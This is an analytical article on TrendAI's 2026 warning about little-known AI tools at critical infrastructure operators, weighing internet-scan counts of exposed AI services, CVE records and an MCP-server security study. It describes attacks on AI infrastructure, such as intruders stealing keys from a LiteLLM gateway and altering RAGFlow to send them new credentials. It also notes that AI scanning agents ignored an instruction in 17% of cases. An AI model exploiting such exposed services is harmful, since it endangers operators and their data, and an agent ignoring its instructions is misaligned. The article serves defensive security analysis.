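# TrendAI's warning about little-known AI tools at critical infrastructure operators

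## What TrendAI said in September 2026

TrendAI is the enterprise security business of Trend Micro, a cybersecurity company listed in Tokyo. In September 2026 it warned that artificial intelligence (AI) tools from little-known vendors endanger the critical infrastructure operators that use them. Critical infrastructure operators run services society depends on, such as electricity, water, health care or transport. The warning is about software these organisations adopt for their own work, not about attackers using AI against them, a more familiar worry that TrendAI also publishes on.

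Geller (2026) reported the warning on 28 September in *Niche AI tools pose major cybersecurity risk to infrastructure operators*, an article for the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. According to Geller's summary, TrendAI claims that niche AI tools create serious security hazards for the infrastructure organisations that use them. The vendors have often had little security scrutiny, so it is hard to know how well they protect their products. The people who built today's vetting tools and processes did not have obscure AI services in mind. In vetting, an organisation checks a product and its vendor before allowing the product's use, and repeats the checks afterwards.

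The word "major" comes from the headline. In the text, Geller paraphrased TrendAI's warning as "serious cybersecurity hazards", without quotation marks, so "serious" may not be TrendAI's word either. The difference is small, but "major" could lead readers to rank niche tools against an operator's other security problems, and TrendAI's claim, as Geller reported it, included no such comparison.

### The report behind the warning

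The report, *Aftershocks: The Hidden Cost of Speed at Scale*, covers AI security in the first half of 2026. Its title, evidence base and headline figures come from *KI-Angriffe treffen im ersten Halbjahr 2026 nicht das Modell, sondern sein Umfeld* (2026), an article on the Swiss business news site Moneycab. Geller's story also includes one of those figures, a count of 43,175, which shows that both articles describe the same report. The source for the warning about niche tools is Geller's news summary.

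TrendAI drew on its own telemetry (data that security products collect from the systems they watch) and research into software flaws, publicly reported incidents, and a survey of contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a competition in which hackers win prizes for breaking into products. Earlier editions came out on 29 July 2025 and 3 March 2026, according to Trend Micro's *State of AI 2025* (2026). The March edition, *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws) for 2025, up 34.6% on the year before. The count is a poor guide to niche tools, because a flaw enters the catalogue only after somebody has found and reported it.

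TrendAI's main argument in *Aftershocks* was that few AI security incidents in the first half of 2026 began with an attack on a model. It said most came from old weaknesses in the systems around the models: services without a login, unpatched software, carelessly kept passwords and keys, and abused trust. In its view, AI adds speed to such attacks. Its analysis of Pwn2Own suggested that AI can cut the time between the disclosure of a flaw and a working attack from weeks to hours.

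The warning about niche tools is one part of a broad report. Geller mentioned two others, vulnerable trust relationships and insecure core infrastructure in the AI industry. In a trust relationship, one system accepts requests from another without checking each one afresh. Core infrastructure is the servers and software that AI products run on. The report's general thesis, that ordinary weaknesses cause most incidents, also makes the warning about niche tools easier to test, because one can check whether a small AI vendor leaves more systems open without a login than a large vendor does, or takes longer to patch.

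A niche AI tool, in the sense that fits Geller's account, is a product or service from a vendor that few customers know and few outside researchers have examined. The nearest figure in Moneycab's list is the 1,468 tools that TrendAI found in use in only one industry. The two categories overlap but aren't the same, since a program for reading X-rays might be used only in hospitals and still be well known to radiologists and studied by researchers for years. The warning is about products such as a chatbot from a two-person company that no one has ever tested, even if it is used in ten industries.

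### What TrendAI sells

TrendAI's customers are companies and governments. In a July press release, TrendAI (2026) called itself "the global AI security leader" and claimed customers in 185 countries. An interview article, クラウド Watch's *「AIは攻撃者にも防御側にも強力な武器になる」* (2026), dates the brand's launch to April 2026, although the March report already used the name. Trend Micro is much older and has other businesses. One of them, Magna, advises customers on AI systems and builds and runs them, according to the company menu in Trend Micro's *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026).

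TrendAI's main product is Vision One, a security platform that it advertises in the menu above its research articles, including *From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats*. Some articles also promote the product themselves. For example, the first featured article in *Deep Research*, TrendAI's research index, is a guide to controlling AI agents with Vision One and a program from the chipmaker Nvidia.

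TrendAI has a commercial interest in the warning. Its July press release promised customers "full AI visibility", which will appeal to an operator who has just read that unknown AI tools are a hazard on its network. That interest doesn't make the warning false. Security companies see a great deal of attack data that academics and journalists do not, and much of what the public knows about intrusions comes from companies with products to sell. The interest matters most for adjectives like "serious" and for claims nobody has measured, and least for figures other people can check, such as the number of servers open to the internet.

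### Offices, plants and the AI tools in them

Most computers at a water company handle email, bills and staff records, as in any office. Engineers call these systems information technology (IT). Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. An intruder in the IT network can steal data or lock files, while one in the OT can change what the machinery does. According to TrendAI's July press release, attackers aligned with Iran tampered with fuel-tank gauges at sites in the United States in the first half of 2026, after finding OT exposed to the internet.

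OT is also harder to protect because some of it is old and some cannot be patched. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) summarised a November report in which an industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, called for special protection for such equipment and more money for operators that cannot afford good security. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) described how OT systems drew less attention from the security industry because they are so specialised, which also deterred many hackers because attacks took expertise and effort. The security experts Alspach interviewed think AI is now reducing the expertise and effort needed.

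AI products reach an operator in several forms, and it matters which one is at issue.

A hosted service runs on the vendor's computers, and customers send their data to it. ChatGPT is the best-known example. The safety of the data then depends on how well the vendor guards its own systems, which the customer mostly cannot see. Hosted services fit TrendAI's warning most closely.

Other AI arrives as a feature in software an organisation already has. TrendAI pointed out in its research index that Google's Chrome browser installs a 4.27-gigabyte AI model on qualifying desktop computers without asking. Any website with an encrypted connection can then run the model without the user's consent. An operator might have approved Chrome years ago and never made any decision about AI. A small supplier of maintenance software can also add an AI feature in an update without asking.

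The remaining form is self-hosted software, which the organisation installs on machines it controls. Ollama, a free program for running language models, is a common example. The data can stay in-house, but the organisation has to patch the software and restrict who can reach it. TrendAI found thousands of Ollama installations open to the internet, most of them running outdated versions. That is a real problem, but such findings do little to support a warning about obscure vendors, because Ollama is widely known and the fault lies largely with whoever set up those machines.

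Both hosted and self-hosted AI are now routine. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026) reported on a study by Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns. Wiz examined hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025 and found hosted AI services in 81% of them and self-hosted AI software in 90%. The environments belong to all sorts of companies that rent computing power, so the figures can't be applied to water utilities. They also cover both well-known and obscure AI products.

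### The warning as an argument

The conclusion TrendAI wants is that niche AI tools are a serious hazard to the operators that use them. It takes four premises to get there:

1. Critical infrastructure operators use niche AI tools.
2. Outside researchers have examined these tools less than well-known ones, and the tools may be less secure as a result.
3. The operators' vetting does not catch the problem.
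4. An attacker who compromised such a tool could do serious harm.

TrendAI's reported data relate mainly to the first premise and, to a lesser extent, the fourth. In Geller's and Moneycab's accounts, TrendAI asserts the second and third without giving data.

The evidence for the first premise is the internet scan, which found AI services in 25 industries, and the 1,468 single-industry tools. Specialised AI products are evidently common, but this evidence doesn't show how many of their users run a power grid or a hospital, or how many of the vendors are obscure in the relevant sense. Still, the premise is modest. It would be surprising if no water company anywhere had signed up for an AI service from a start-up, so the doubt is about how common this is.

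The second premise combines the claim that small vendors get less scrutiny with the claim that their products are less secure. The first is close to true by definition, given what "niche" means here, but the second does not follow from it. Geller reported that it is difficult to tell how well these vendors protect their products. An operator can reasonably treat that uncertainty as a hazard in itself, because it cannot tell careful start-ups from careless ones and has to allow for both. But this is a weaker claim than saying that most of them are careless, which would need to be supported by a comparison between niche tools and well-known ones. None of the five headline findings in Moneycab's article makes that comparison.

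One of the five even gives mild support to the opposite view. More than 70% of the attack programs that buyers seek on criminal markets exploit flaws over two years old. Those buyers presumably want flaws in software that many victims still run, so a tool with forty customers would be a poor investment for them. But an attacker who has already chosen a particular utility may welcome finding that it uses a tool nobody has tested.

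TrendAI's sources offer little evidence of how often vetting fails for small AI vendors. The only survey among them was of contestants at a hacking competition. Telemetry and research into software flaws can show that a weak product is in use somewhere, and a published incident might occasionally reveal that a buyer had checked the product and missed the flaw. Measuring the failure rate would require asking the people who do the vetting or looking at their files. The reasoning also has a gap, because a vetting process can work on products its designers never thought of. An AI start-up filling in a questionnaire written for payroll software would still have to say whether it encrypts customers' data, and the answer would still be informative. TrendAI may well be right that vetting misses something important, but Geller's summary includes only the claim that the process wasn't designed for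 such products, which doesn't establish that it fails to catch their flaws.

TrendAI's scan supports the fourth premise for one kind of harm, the leak of medical records. The scan found exposed MCP servers, programs that let an AI model use outside data and tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Some of them gave access to patient records without a login. Health care is critical infrastructure, and most people would consider such a leak serious. This finding alone doesn't establish whether the software on those servers came from obscure vendors.

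There is less support for the risk of physical disruption. Moneycab's list of findings contains no case in which an attacker reached a pump or turbine through an AI tool. In the fuel-tank attacks, the intruders targeted OT that was already open to the internet, and TrendAI's account mentions no AI tool on the victims' side. Physical disruption would still be serious if it happened. The IT Nerd's summary cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours.

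## What internet scans show about exposed AI services

TrendAI bases its first premise, that infrastructure operators use niche AI tools, largely on an internet scan. A scanning program sends short messages to many addresses and records the replies. Geller reported that TrendAI scanned 21.6 million URLs (the addresses of web pages and services) and 4.6 million devices. These numbers measure how much TrendAI searched, not how many AI tools it found.

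The search was large but far from complete. IPv4, the older of the internet's two numbering systems, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so 4.6 million devices with one address each would use roughly 0.1% of them. With such a small share, what the results show depends heavily on how TrendAI selected the devices. If the company started from addresses it already associated with certain industries, the results could be informative about those industries but couldn't be extrapolated to the whole internet.

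### How a scan works

A scanner sends a request to a port at an internet address and waits for a reply. The address leads to a computer, and the port is a number that distinguishes the services running on it. Ollama, for example, normally uses port 11434. Censys, a company that sells scanning data and security tools, tries the entire public IPv4 range, according to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026). But each address has 65,535 ports, so a service on an unusual one can go unnoticed for longer, and the newer numbering system, IPv6, has far too many addresses for anyone to try them all. Some networks also block scanners. Girnus and colleagues relied on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for their March report for TrendAI. They saw the number of Chinese Ollama servers drop suddenly in early 2025 and had no good explanation, but one of their guesses was that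 Shodan could no longer see the servers.

Next, the scanner reads the reply, which often includes a page title, the name of the software and sometimes its version, all of which anyone can fake. Security researchers run decoys, known as honeypots, that imitate vulnerable software to record attacks on it, and a good decoy looks real to a scanner. False entries led Censys to correct its own count of exposed industrial control systems. In July Cybersecurity Dive reported that count as 138,000 in early 2026, up from 129,000 in 2024. In August Censys (2026) inspected the systems again and removed some that were probably not real, though it didn't say whether they were decoys. The correction lowered the count by only about 3%, to 134,000, but cut the growth since 2024 from about 7% to about 4%.

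The scanner then compares the reply with a list of signatures, which are patterns typical of particular products. People write these signatures for products they have heard of, and a product without one shows up only as a generic web server.

Missing signatures matter most for TrendAI's warning because scanners are more likely to lack them for little-known products. Decoys and blocked networks also make a count less accurate, but they have no obvious connection with how well known a product is. A scan could find 100,000 copies of a famous program and miss all 50 copies of a niche one, and the result would look like evidence that niche tools are rare. An assistant that a dozen water companies use might never get a signature, whereas popular software soon does. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, first came with a control panel on 5 January 2026. *The internet's attack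 surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys saw two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April.

Scanners can partly get around this problem with MCP servers. These all follow the same protocol, so a scanner can recognise one by how it communicates, even if nobody at the scanning company knows the product. It can often also get a list of the tools the server offers. Obscure software is therefore easier to find when it runs as an MCP server than when each product needs its own signature. This method misses niche tools that don't use the protocol.

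To check for a login, the scanner requests something a stranger shouldn't be able to get and records whether the service refuses. This is fairly easy with Ollama, which has no login of its own. By default, only the computer it runs on can reach it, and Girnus and colleagues advised owners to put it behind a separate web server that checks who is making each request. An Ollama server that replies to a stranger's query is therefore probably open to everyone. Other products are harder to judge, because a server might reveal its version to anyone but require a password for everything else. A scanning company also can't legitimately test for weak passwords such as "admin", since a correct guess would be a break-in. Scans therefore detect missing logins much more reliably than weak passwords.

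The last step is to identify the owner, which scanners often cannot do. Public records list the organisation that holds each block of addresses, which may be enough to identify a big company with its own block. For a rented cloud server, the record usually lists Amazon, Google or another provider. Pogorelec noted that much remote industrial equipment is on mobile networks, where the records list the phone company. Sometimes a logo or a security certificate identifies the owner. Cloud hosting also makes it harder to tell which country the owner is in. The United States had by far the most Ollama servers in TrendAI's March data, but Girnus and colleagues warned that many may belong to users elsewhere who rent American machines.

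Counting addresses is also a poor way to count owners. One organisation with ten servers can appear ten times, and a server whose address changes can appear twice. Hundreds of websites can also share a single cloud address, in which case a scanner needs a site's name to reach it. TrendAI's list of URLs could help because a URL contains that name.

### TrendAI's and Censys's counts

TrendAI's March report shows most clearly how much a count can shrink as the checks get stricter. With Shodan's help, Girnus and colleagues scanned more than 313,000 exposed servers from the start of September to mid-December 2025. Nearly 230,000 appeared to have hosted Ollama at some point in that period. The team then sent basic status queries and confirmed only the servers that gave the expected replies, just over 113,000, or about half. Some of the rest may have shut down or moved, or their owners may have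 restricted access, and others may never have run Ollama.

In the same report, Girnus and colleagues counted more than 35,000 exposed copies of ComfyUI, a program used mostly to generate images. They suspected that a single cloud provider was installing it automatically on every AI server it rented out. If so, a large share of those copies come from one company's default settings, and some of its customers may not know the program is there.

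The researchers also found 2,500 servers running Chroma, a database that AI applications search for relevant text. To learn what some of them contained, they loaded a sample of documents onto an isolated machine, had an IBM language model sort them into categories, and deleted each document immediately. The categories included personnel records, prices and personal information. For ethical reasons, no human read the documents, so nobody could check the model's work. The researchers advised taking the results with "a large pinch of salt".

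Exposed MCP servers were much rarer. The team found 1,467, nearly three times as many as in its first count. Of these, 1,227 still used a communication method that the protocol's developers had deprecated. The servers on 70 machines offered a tool called "execute_sql", which runs any database query it receives. Another 39 machines ran software that stores an AI agent's memory, which can include old conversations and business details.

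Censys covered more products. In a July 2026 preview, it reported that over 294,000 IP addresses exposed at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Cybersecurity Dive dated the higher figure to early 2026, but Censys said the increase took nine months, which puts the figure in July. In its full report that October, Censys gave lower numbers. According to Pogorelec, it counted 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, across 44 products.

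| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues | September to mid-December 2025 | Servers that hosted Ollama at some point | Nearly 230,000 |
| Girnus and colleagues | September to mid-December 2025 | Servers whose replies confirmed Ollama | Over 113,000 |
| Girnus and colleagues | Second half of 2025 | Exposed MCP servers | 1,467 |
| Censys, preview | October 2025 and July 2026 | IP addresses exposing any of 43 AI tools | About 183,000, then over 294,000 |
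| Pogorelec, on Censys's full report | October 2025 and July 2026 | IP addresses exposing any of 44 AI products | 164,088, then 267,915 |

Adding these figures up could count the same Ollama server more than once, and ranking them would be misleading. TrendAI's 230,000 servers for Ollama alone exceed Censys's October total for all 44 products, even though October falls within TrendAI's period. The most likely reason is that TrendAI included every server that had hosted Ollama at any time in almost four months, while Censys counted only what was exposed on a given date. If servers come and go, TrendAI's count would keep growing even if the number exposed at any one time stayed the same.

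Even TrendAI's stricter figure is hard to reconcile with Censys's data. In July, the most common product in that data was n8n, a program for automating office tasks that can connect AI models to other software, followed by OpenClaw. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports a little over 54,000 exposed OpenClaw panels. Censys also tracks Ollama, so its Ollama count must have been lower than that, and so less than half of the 113,000 TrendAI counted the previous autumn. Ollama may have become less exposed in the meantime, or the two companies may identify it differently, but the published totals aren't enough to tell which.

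Other studies differ even more in what they count. eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the security company Black Kite looked at 18,160 AI companies. A vendor with a thousand servers would count once in that study and up to a thousand times in a scan of addresses.

Changes over time are more trustworthy, as long as one company measures them the same way throughout. Censys's totals fell by around a tenth between the preview and the full report, but the growth rate changed only from 61% to 63%, so it is reasonable to believe that exposed AI software became much more common in those nine months. Some caution is still needed, because false entries accounted for almost half of the apparent growth in the industrial figures before they were corrected.

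A few popular programs also make up most of Censys's count. n8n accounted for 113,926 addresses, and together with OpenClaw it made up over 60% of the July total. The other 42 products shared roughly 100,000 addresses, and several of these products, including Ollama, are also well known.

### Exposed, unprotected and flawed

An exposed service is one that anyone on the public internet can reach, whether or not it asks for a login. Exposure alone is not a security failure, since every bank with a website has an exposed service. It becomes a concern when the service is unprotected, meaning that strangers can use it without logging in, or when its software is flawed, meaning that it contains a mistake an attacker can exploit. Whether the service belongs to an infrastructure operator affects the consequences of an attack more than the chance of one.

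The "execute_sql" tool on those 70 machines is designed to run database queries. If the owner hasn't set up a login or other controls, a stranger can use it to copy the data without exploiting any flaw in the code.

Hinton reported that Censys could read the version number on 89% of the exposed n8n servers, and that 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. That comes to about 77,000 of the 114,000 exposed servers. But Sabin pointed out that the findings don't establish that those servers are open to attack. A flaw may affect only a feature the owner has switched off, or may require the attacker to log in first. Censys makes a similar point about exposure in general in its report. The number is still alarming, and the servers need checking, because n8n stores the passwords and keys for the services it connects to, and an owner who hasn't updated the program may well have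 neglected other precautions.

Headlines tend to use the biggest number available, and the number relevant to TrendAI's warning may be much smaller. Suppose a hypothetical scan finds 40,000 exposed AI services.

- 3% of them belong to infrastructure operators, which leaves 1,200.
- 20% of those 1,200 are little-known products, which leaves 240.
- Half of those 240 lack a login, which leaves 120.

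Those 120 services could be a serious problem for the organisations that run them, but the figure of 40,000 alone would make the problem look more than 300 times as large.

The result is also very sensitive to the percentages. If each one were twice as high, 960 services would remain, and if each were half as high, only 15 would. The first percentage depends on finding the owners, which scanners do badly. The second requires a definition of "little-known" and can only cover products that the scanner recognised. Suppose the operators in the example also ran 500 exposed services from vendors so obscure that no signature exists for them. The true number of little-known services would then be 740 instead of 240, and if half of the extra ones lacked a login, the final figure would be 370, but the scan would not reveal the error.

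### Scans and the first premise

If TrendAI's scan finds one exposed AI service, and TrendAI correctly traces it to a hospital and establishes that hardly anyone has heard of the vendor, then at least one operator uses a niche AI tool. A modest version of the premise needs little more than a few such cases. When a server's address doesn't show who runs it, its contents sometimes help. For instance, whoever ran the MCP servers with patient records probably worked in health care or supplied somebody who did, unless the records were test data.

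Estimating how common the tools are from such cases is much harder. It would require a list of operators and a way to find every AI service each one uses. Even with that list, a scanner would miss services on rented cloud machines and products it had no signatures for. If it excluded decoys and services attributed to the wrong owner, its count would be a minimum, and the true figure could be many times higher.

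A bigger limitation is that scans are best at finding self-hosted software, such as n8n, while the warning applies most closely to hosted services. When a hospital's staff use a start-up's chatbot, the connection runs outward from the hospital to the vendor, so a scan of the hospital's addresses won't find the chatbot. A scan of the vendor's addresses may find a login page, but that page is meant to be public and doesn't show whether the vendor's customers include hospitals.

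TrendAI's figure of 1,468 single-industry tools is more relevant here because it covers over thirty times as many products as Censys's list, so TrendAI evidently looked well beyond the best-known AI software. However, a tool that TrendAI saw at only one organisation would automatically count as belonging to a single industry, even if it were a general-purpose writing assistant. Some of the 1,468 could therefore be rare rather than specialised. The figure is still partly useful for TrendAI's warning about little-known tools, since a tool that turns up only once in a large search has a fair chance of being obscure.

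Better evidence would come from logs of outgoing connections on the operators' own networks. These logs show which AI services staff contact, including ones they never asked permission to use and hosted tools that no scan could link to the organisation. If TrendAI's telemetry includes outgoing connections, the company could publish the share of its infrastructure customers that connect to little-known AI vendors. This would test the premise far more directly than a larger scan.

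## Whether a little-known AI tool is a less secure one

If an operator's network logs showed staff sending documents to a little-known AI start-up, TrendAI's first premise would hold for that operator, but it would still be unclear whether the documents were at risk. That depends on the second premise, which could mean either that niche AI tools have more security flaws than well-known ones or that nobody knows how many they have. Geller's summary mainly supports the second reading, although the headline more readily suggests the first.

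An operator that believed the first reading would choose the well-known product without examining either one, while an operator that believed only the second would want somebody to test the small vendor's product and might buy it.

### What a short CVE record means

An obvious way to compare two products is to look both up in the CVE catalogue and count the entries. But the catalogue leaves out every flaw that nobody has found, and every flaw that somebody found and kept quiet about:

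published flaws = actual flaws × share found and published

Suppose a well-known product has 20 flaws, and researchers have published 5% of them. An obscure product has 100 flaws, and researchers have published 1%. Each product has one CVE entry, although the obscure one has five times as many flaws. A buyer can't estimate the number of flaws from the number of entries without knowing roughly what share has been published, and nobody knows that share for a niche tool.

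In practice the share varies a lot. Girnus and colleagues counted 194 AI-related CVEs in 2020 and 539 in 2021. They called the jump artificial because it came from one audit, Google's review of its own machine-learning library TensorFlow, rather than from a decline in the software's quality. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a similar effect with the Linux operating system. In February 2024 the Linux project gained the right to issue its own CVEs and began assigning them to thousands of bug fixes, which raised its totals for 2024 and 2025.

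Researchers also tend to look for flaws where the fame and money are. TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative pays outsiders for reports of flaws. Girnus and colleagues reported that 15 of its 35 AI-related cases concerned Nvidia and eight concerned the Chinese internet company Tencent. All other AI vendors together accounted for the remaining 12.

Two teams can estimate the share of a product's flaws they have found by testing it separately. If the first team finds 10 flaws and the second finds 8, with 4 in common, the second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it finds flaws in general at that rate, its 8 are about 40% of the total, which would be about 20. The real total is probably higher, because both teams will find the easy flaws. This method is still much better than counting CVEs, but by definition few outsiders have tested a niche tool even once.

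### Hosted services and the CVE catalogue

CVE records are even less informative about hosted services, the kind of AI product that TrendAI's warning fits best. Seifried and Chin (2018), in *CVE and Cloud Services, Part 1*, explained that a flaw generally qualified for an entry only if customers controlled the software or could install it themselves, so a flaw on the vendor's own servers usually did not get one.

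The CVE Program has since dropped that restriction. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, say that the organisations that issue entries must not decide solely on the type of technology, and mention cloud services and AI. But an entry still requires somebody to make the flaw public. A vendor that issues CVEs for its own products gets the first chance to decide whether to create an entry. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or doesn't respond for 72 hours, the decision passes to others. The rules recommend but don't require an entry if the flaw could do significant harm or if anyone besides the vendor has to act on it. A start-up that finds and fixes a flaw in its own server may never tell anyone, and its customers have no update to install that would alert them.

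Even a published flaw can lose its CVE entry. In January, Kisaragi (2026) wrote on the Full Disclosure mailing list about flaws in Convercent, a hosted whistleblowing platform from EQS Group. The CVE Program had revoked the entries after EQS objected that customers do not install or update the product themselves. Another list member, who signed as Art, replied that the rules already allowed entries for hosted services, and that it would have been better to keep the two entries and tag them as covering a hosted service. SecurityWeek reported that Google Cloud would issue CVEs for critical flaws even when customers did not need to do anything. A customer comparing CVE records would therefore see more entries for a company that disclosed its flaws more openly.

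The rules also discourage entries for well-documented settings that an authorised user has changed. If an owner makes the serious mistake of opening an Ollama server to the whole internet, it will probably never appear in the catalogue.

### TrendAI's study of popularity and security

Three months before the warning, TrendAI published evidence against the first reading. *Stars Don't Save You*, which TrendAI's *AI and Emerging Technologies* index dates to 24 June 2026, tested whether popular, active or verified MCP servers have fewer security problems than others.

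Between November 2025 and March 2026, the researchers collected information about 9,695 MCP servers from four directories. Nearly all the servers were on GitHub, where most open-source developers publish their code. The researchers matched the servers with security problems that TrendAI had found in an earlier study, and 5,832 had at least one. TrendAI set aside 3,573 of these because their only problem was a missing login, which it did not consider serious enough on its own. That left 2,259 servers, or 23% of the sample, with 4,982 problems. The most common problem apart from missing logins was unrestricted access to files, with 880 cases.

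TrendAI then compared the average number of issues per server across groups:

| Sign tested | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity, in GitHub stars | 0, 1–9, 10–49, 50 or more | No significant change |
| Activity, in recorded code changes | 0, 1–9, 10–49, 50–99, 100 or more | Little or no correlation, with the highest average at 0 |
| Vetting | Verified by a directory, not verified | No significant difference |

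GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to follow. The servers with no recorded changes are mostly copies of other projects, and TrendAI thinks their flaws came from the originals. A directory can verify a server by inspecting its code, checking who owns it, or just looking at how popular it is.

At face value, these averages are evidence against the idea that obscure software is less secure. TrendAI was warning developers not to trust a server because it is popular, but the same averages imply that they shouldn't distrust one because it is unpopular. The study is crude, however. TrendAI published averages without correlation coefficients or significance tests, and they could hide a real difference for several reasons.

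It isn't clear which servers the averages include. TrendAI described the popularity comparison as a grouping of servers "affected by security issues", which suggests that it left out servers without any. Suppose 10 of 100 popular servers and 40 of 100 obscure ones are flawed, with two issues on each flawed server. The average per flawed server would be two in both groups, even though an obscure server is four times as likely to be flawed. An average over all the servers would show the difference, with 0.2 issues per popular server and 0.8 per obscure one.

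How the issues were found is a bigger concern. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser described the earlier study, which searched more than 19,000 MCP server repositories (the folders that hold a project's code). An AI agent running on Google's Gemini model flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass with the same model, meant to remove errors, left just over 15,000. The researchers picked 2,287 of those at random and gave them to another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. People then checked the 438 by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable, about 4% of the random sample.

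Many of the rejected reports were technically correct but irrelevant. In some, the agent had found a way to trick a server into changing a database that users were already allowed to change. The agents also ignored instructions. Oliveira and Fiser told one to disregard missing logins, but it still reported them in 17% of instances.

The 4,982 issues in the popularity study must come mostly from the earlier, less reliable passes, unless TrendAI ran further checks that it didn't describe. If most of them are false alarms, and false alarms are equally common in popular and obscure code, they would hide almost any real difference. For example, if a group of popular servers produced 100 alerts, 4 of them real, an equal number of obscure servers with twice as many real flaws would produce 104 alerts, 8 real and 96 false, and the 4% difference would barely show on a bar chart.

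Missing logins make up 2,054 of the 4,982 issues, because TrendAI still counted them on servers that had some other problem. Most MCP servers lack a login whether or not anyone uses them, which also brings the averages for popular and little-known servers closer together. And popular projects tend to have more code. If a server has ten times the code but the same number of flaws, its code is arguably much better, though a customer who installs it faces just as many flaws.

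Other counts of flawed MCP servers vary widely with the method. Securin, another security company, scanned 2,518 repositories and reported vulnerabilities in 70% of them. Oliveira and Fiser put the number of exploitable servers among their 19,000 repositories at 600 to 1,650, with a best estimate of about 770. They got 770 by applying the 4% to the number of repositories, but the 4% is a share of the alerts. Applying it to the 15,000 alerts gives about 610 flaws, not counting any real ones the agents missed. Either figure is several times the 95 CVEs for MCP servers that Girnus and colleagues counted in 2025, so most of the real flaws probably had no public entry.

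The results are also hard to apply to the products in TrendAI's September warning. MCP servers are mostly small, free connectors whose code anyone can read, while a hosted AI service has paying customers, staff, and code that outsiders can't see. The study's top group started at only 50 stars, so the comparison was largely between obscure servers and slightly less obscure ones. One individual case is perhaps the most relevant to an infrastructure operator. A commercial vendor, which TrendAI did not name, sold connections to companies' financial, personnel and identity systems, the kind an operator would most want to protect. Seven of its servers had 77 issues between them, and one let an AI model query the customer's directory of users and computers without a login.

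### Reasons to suspect an obscure product

There are still sensible reasons to expect more flaws from a small vendor. It may have no full-time security staff and be unable to afford a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. SecurityWeek reported that Google Cloud's bounties go up to $100,000, which might be a two-person company's entire budget. According to Security Boulevard's *973 MCP Packages, 71% Single-Maintainer* (2026), one person maintains 71% of 973 MCP packages, and more than half of them were under 30 days old. With one maintainer, there may be nobody else to review a change, or to publish a fix while that person is on holiday.

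Many people also suspect that small developers let AI write their code and don't check it properly. The evidence is mixed. Oliveira and Fiser looked for habits typical of AI-written code, such as emojis and excessive error handling, and found them in 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed exploitable flaws. They estimated that developers had used AI in at least 20% of all the repositories, and concluded that AI-written code was over-represented among the vulnerable ones. But the 20% is a deliberately cautious minimum, and one of the traits they considered, leftover imports of unused code, appeared in half of all the repositories. In contrast, AI tools had contributed under their own names to 8.3% of all repositories but only 3% of the exploitable ones. That 3% is just two of 68 repositories, so it doesn't prove much either.

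A simple mistake at a lesser-known company exposed users' conversations with Chat & Ask AI, a phone app. The app is a "wrapper", which passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, published in January 2026, an independent researcher who goes by Harry found that anyone could register as an authenticated user and read the app's database, because the developer had misconfigured Firebase, a Google service that stores data for apps. Harry reported having access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, and analysed a sample of a million. The files included complete chat histories, and some users had asked about suicide.

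Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) identified the developer as Codeway and reported that data from its other apps was exposed too. The totals are uncertain, since IDStrong's *What You Need to Know about the Chat & Ask AI Data Breach* gives 380 million messages, not 300 million, and 18 million users. It also says Codeway reportedly fixed the fault in all its apps within hours of hearing about it.

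The Codeway leak shows how an app that connects users to a famous model can expose their data. Anyone who trusted OpenAI with a question through the app also trusted Codeway's database, perhaps without noticing. An engineer who pasted a maintenance report into such an app would run the same risk. The app is a poor example of a niche tool, though, because it claimed more than 50 million users. Its popularity didn't prevent the mistake, which suggests that a large user base is no substitute for security testing. A similar leak at an app with 400 users might never have made the news, so we can't tell from press reports whether small apps leak more often.

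### Attackers and popular software

A flaw does harm only if somebody exploits it, and attackers have good reasons to concentrate on popular products. An attack program for software with 50,000 exposed copies takes about as much work to write as one for software with 50. If it works on a tenth of the copies, the attacker gets into 5,000 systems in the first case and five in the second.

LiteLLM is a popular target. It is a gateway, a program that sits between a company's applications and the AI models they use, and it often stores access keys for several model providers. In August, Microsoft (2026) described how attackers had broken into a LiteLLM gateway, most likely through known flaws in an installation open to the internet. They stole keys and passwords, used one of them to get into the gateway's database, and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. They also removed rival mining software,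 which suggests they expected other criminals to have broken in already. Microsoft also described attacks on two other AI programs, the document-search system RAGFlow and the automation tool Kestra. The intruders altered RAGFlow to send them any new keys that users entered.

eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* also reports that attackers exploited LiteLLM on decoy servers that Wiz had set up, and tried to extract credentials from running AI systems.

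Censys found in its scans that the riskiest AI products were also among the fastest growing. The number of exposed copies of Langflow, a program for building AI agents, rose 169% in nine months. Langflow had received 18 CVEs since 2024, 14 of them with a severity score above 8 out of 10, and four were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Exposed copies of LiteLLM rose 97% over the same period, while attackers were exploiting a flaw that let them query its database without logging in. Cybersecurity Dive put the finding more strongly than Censys did, writing that the products with the most significant flaws were the ones appearing most frequently.

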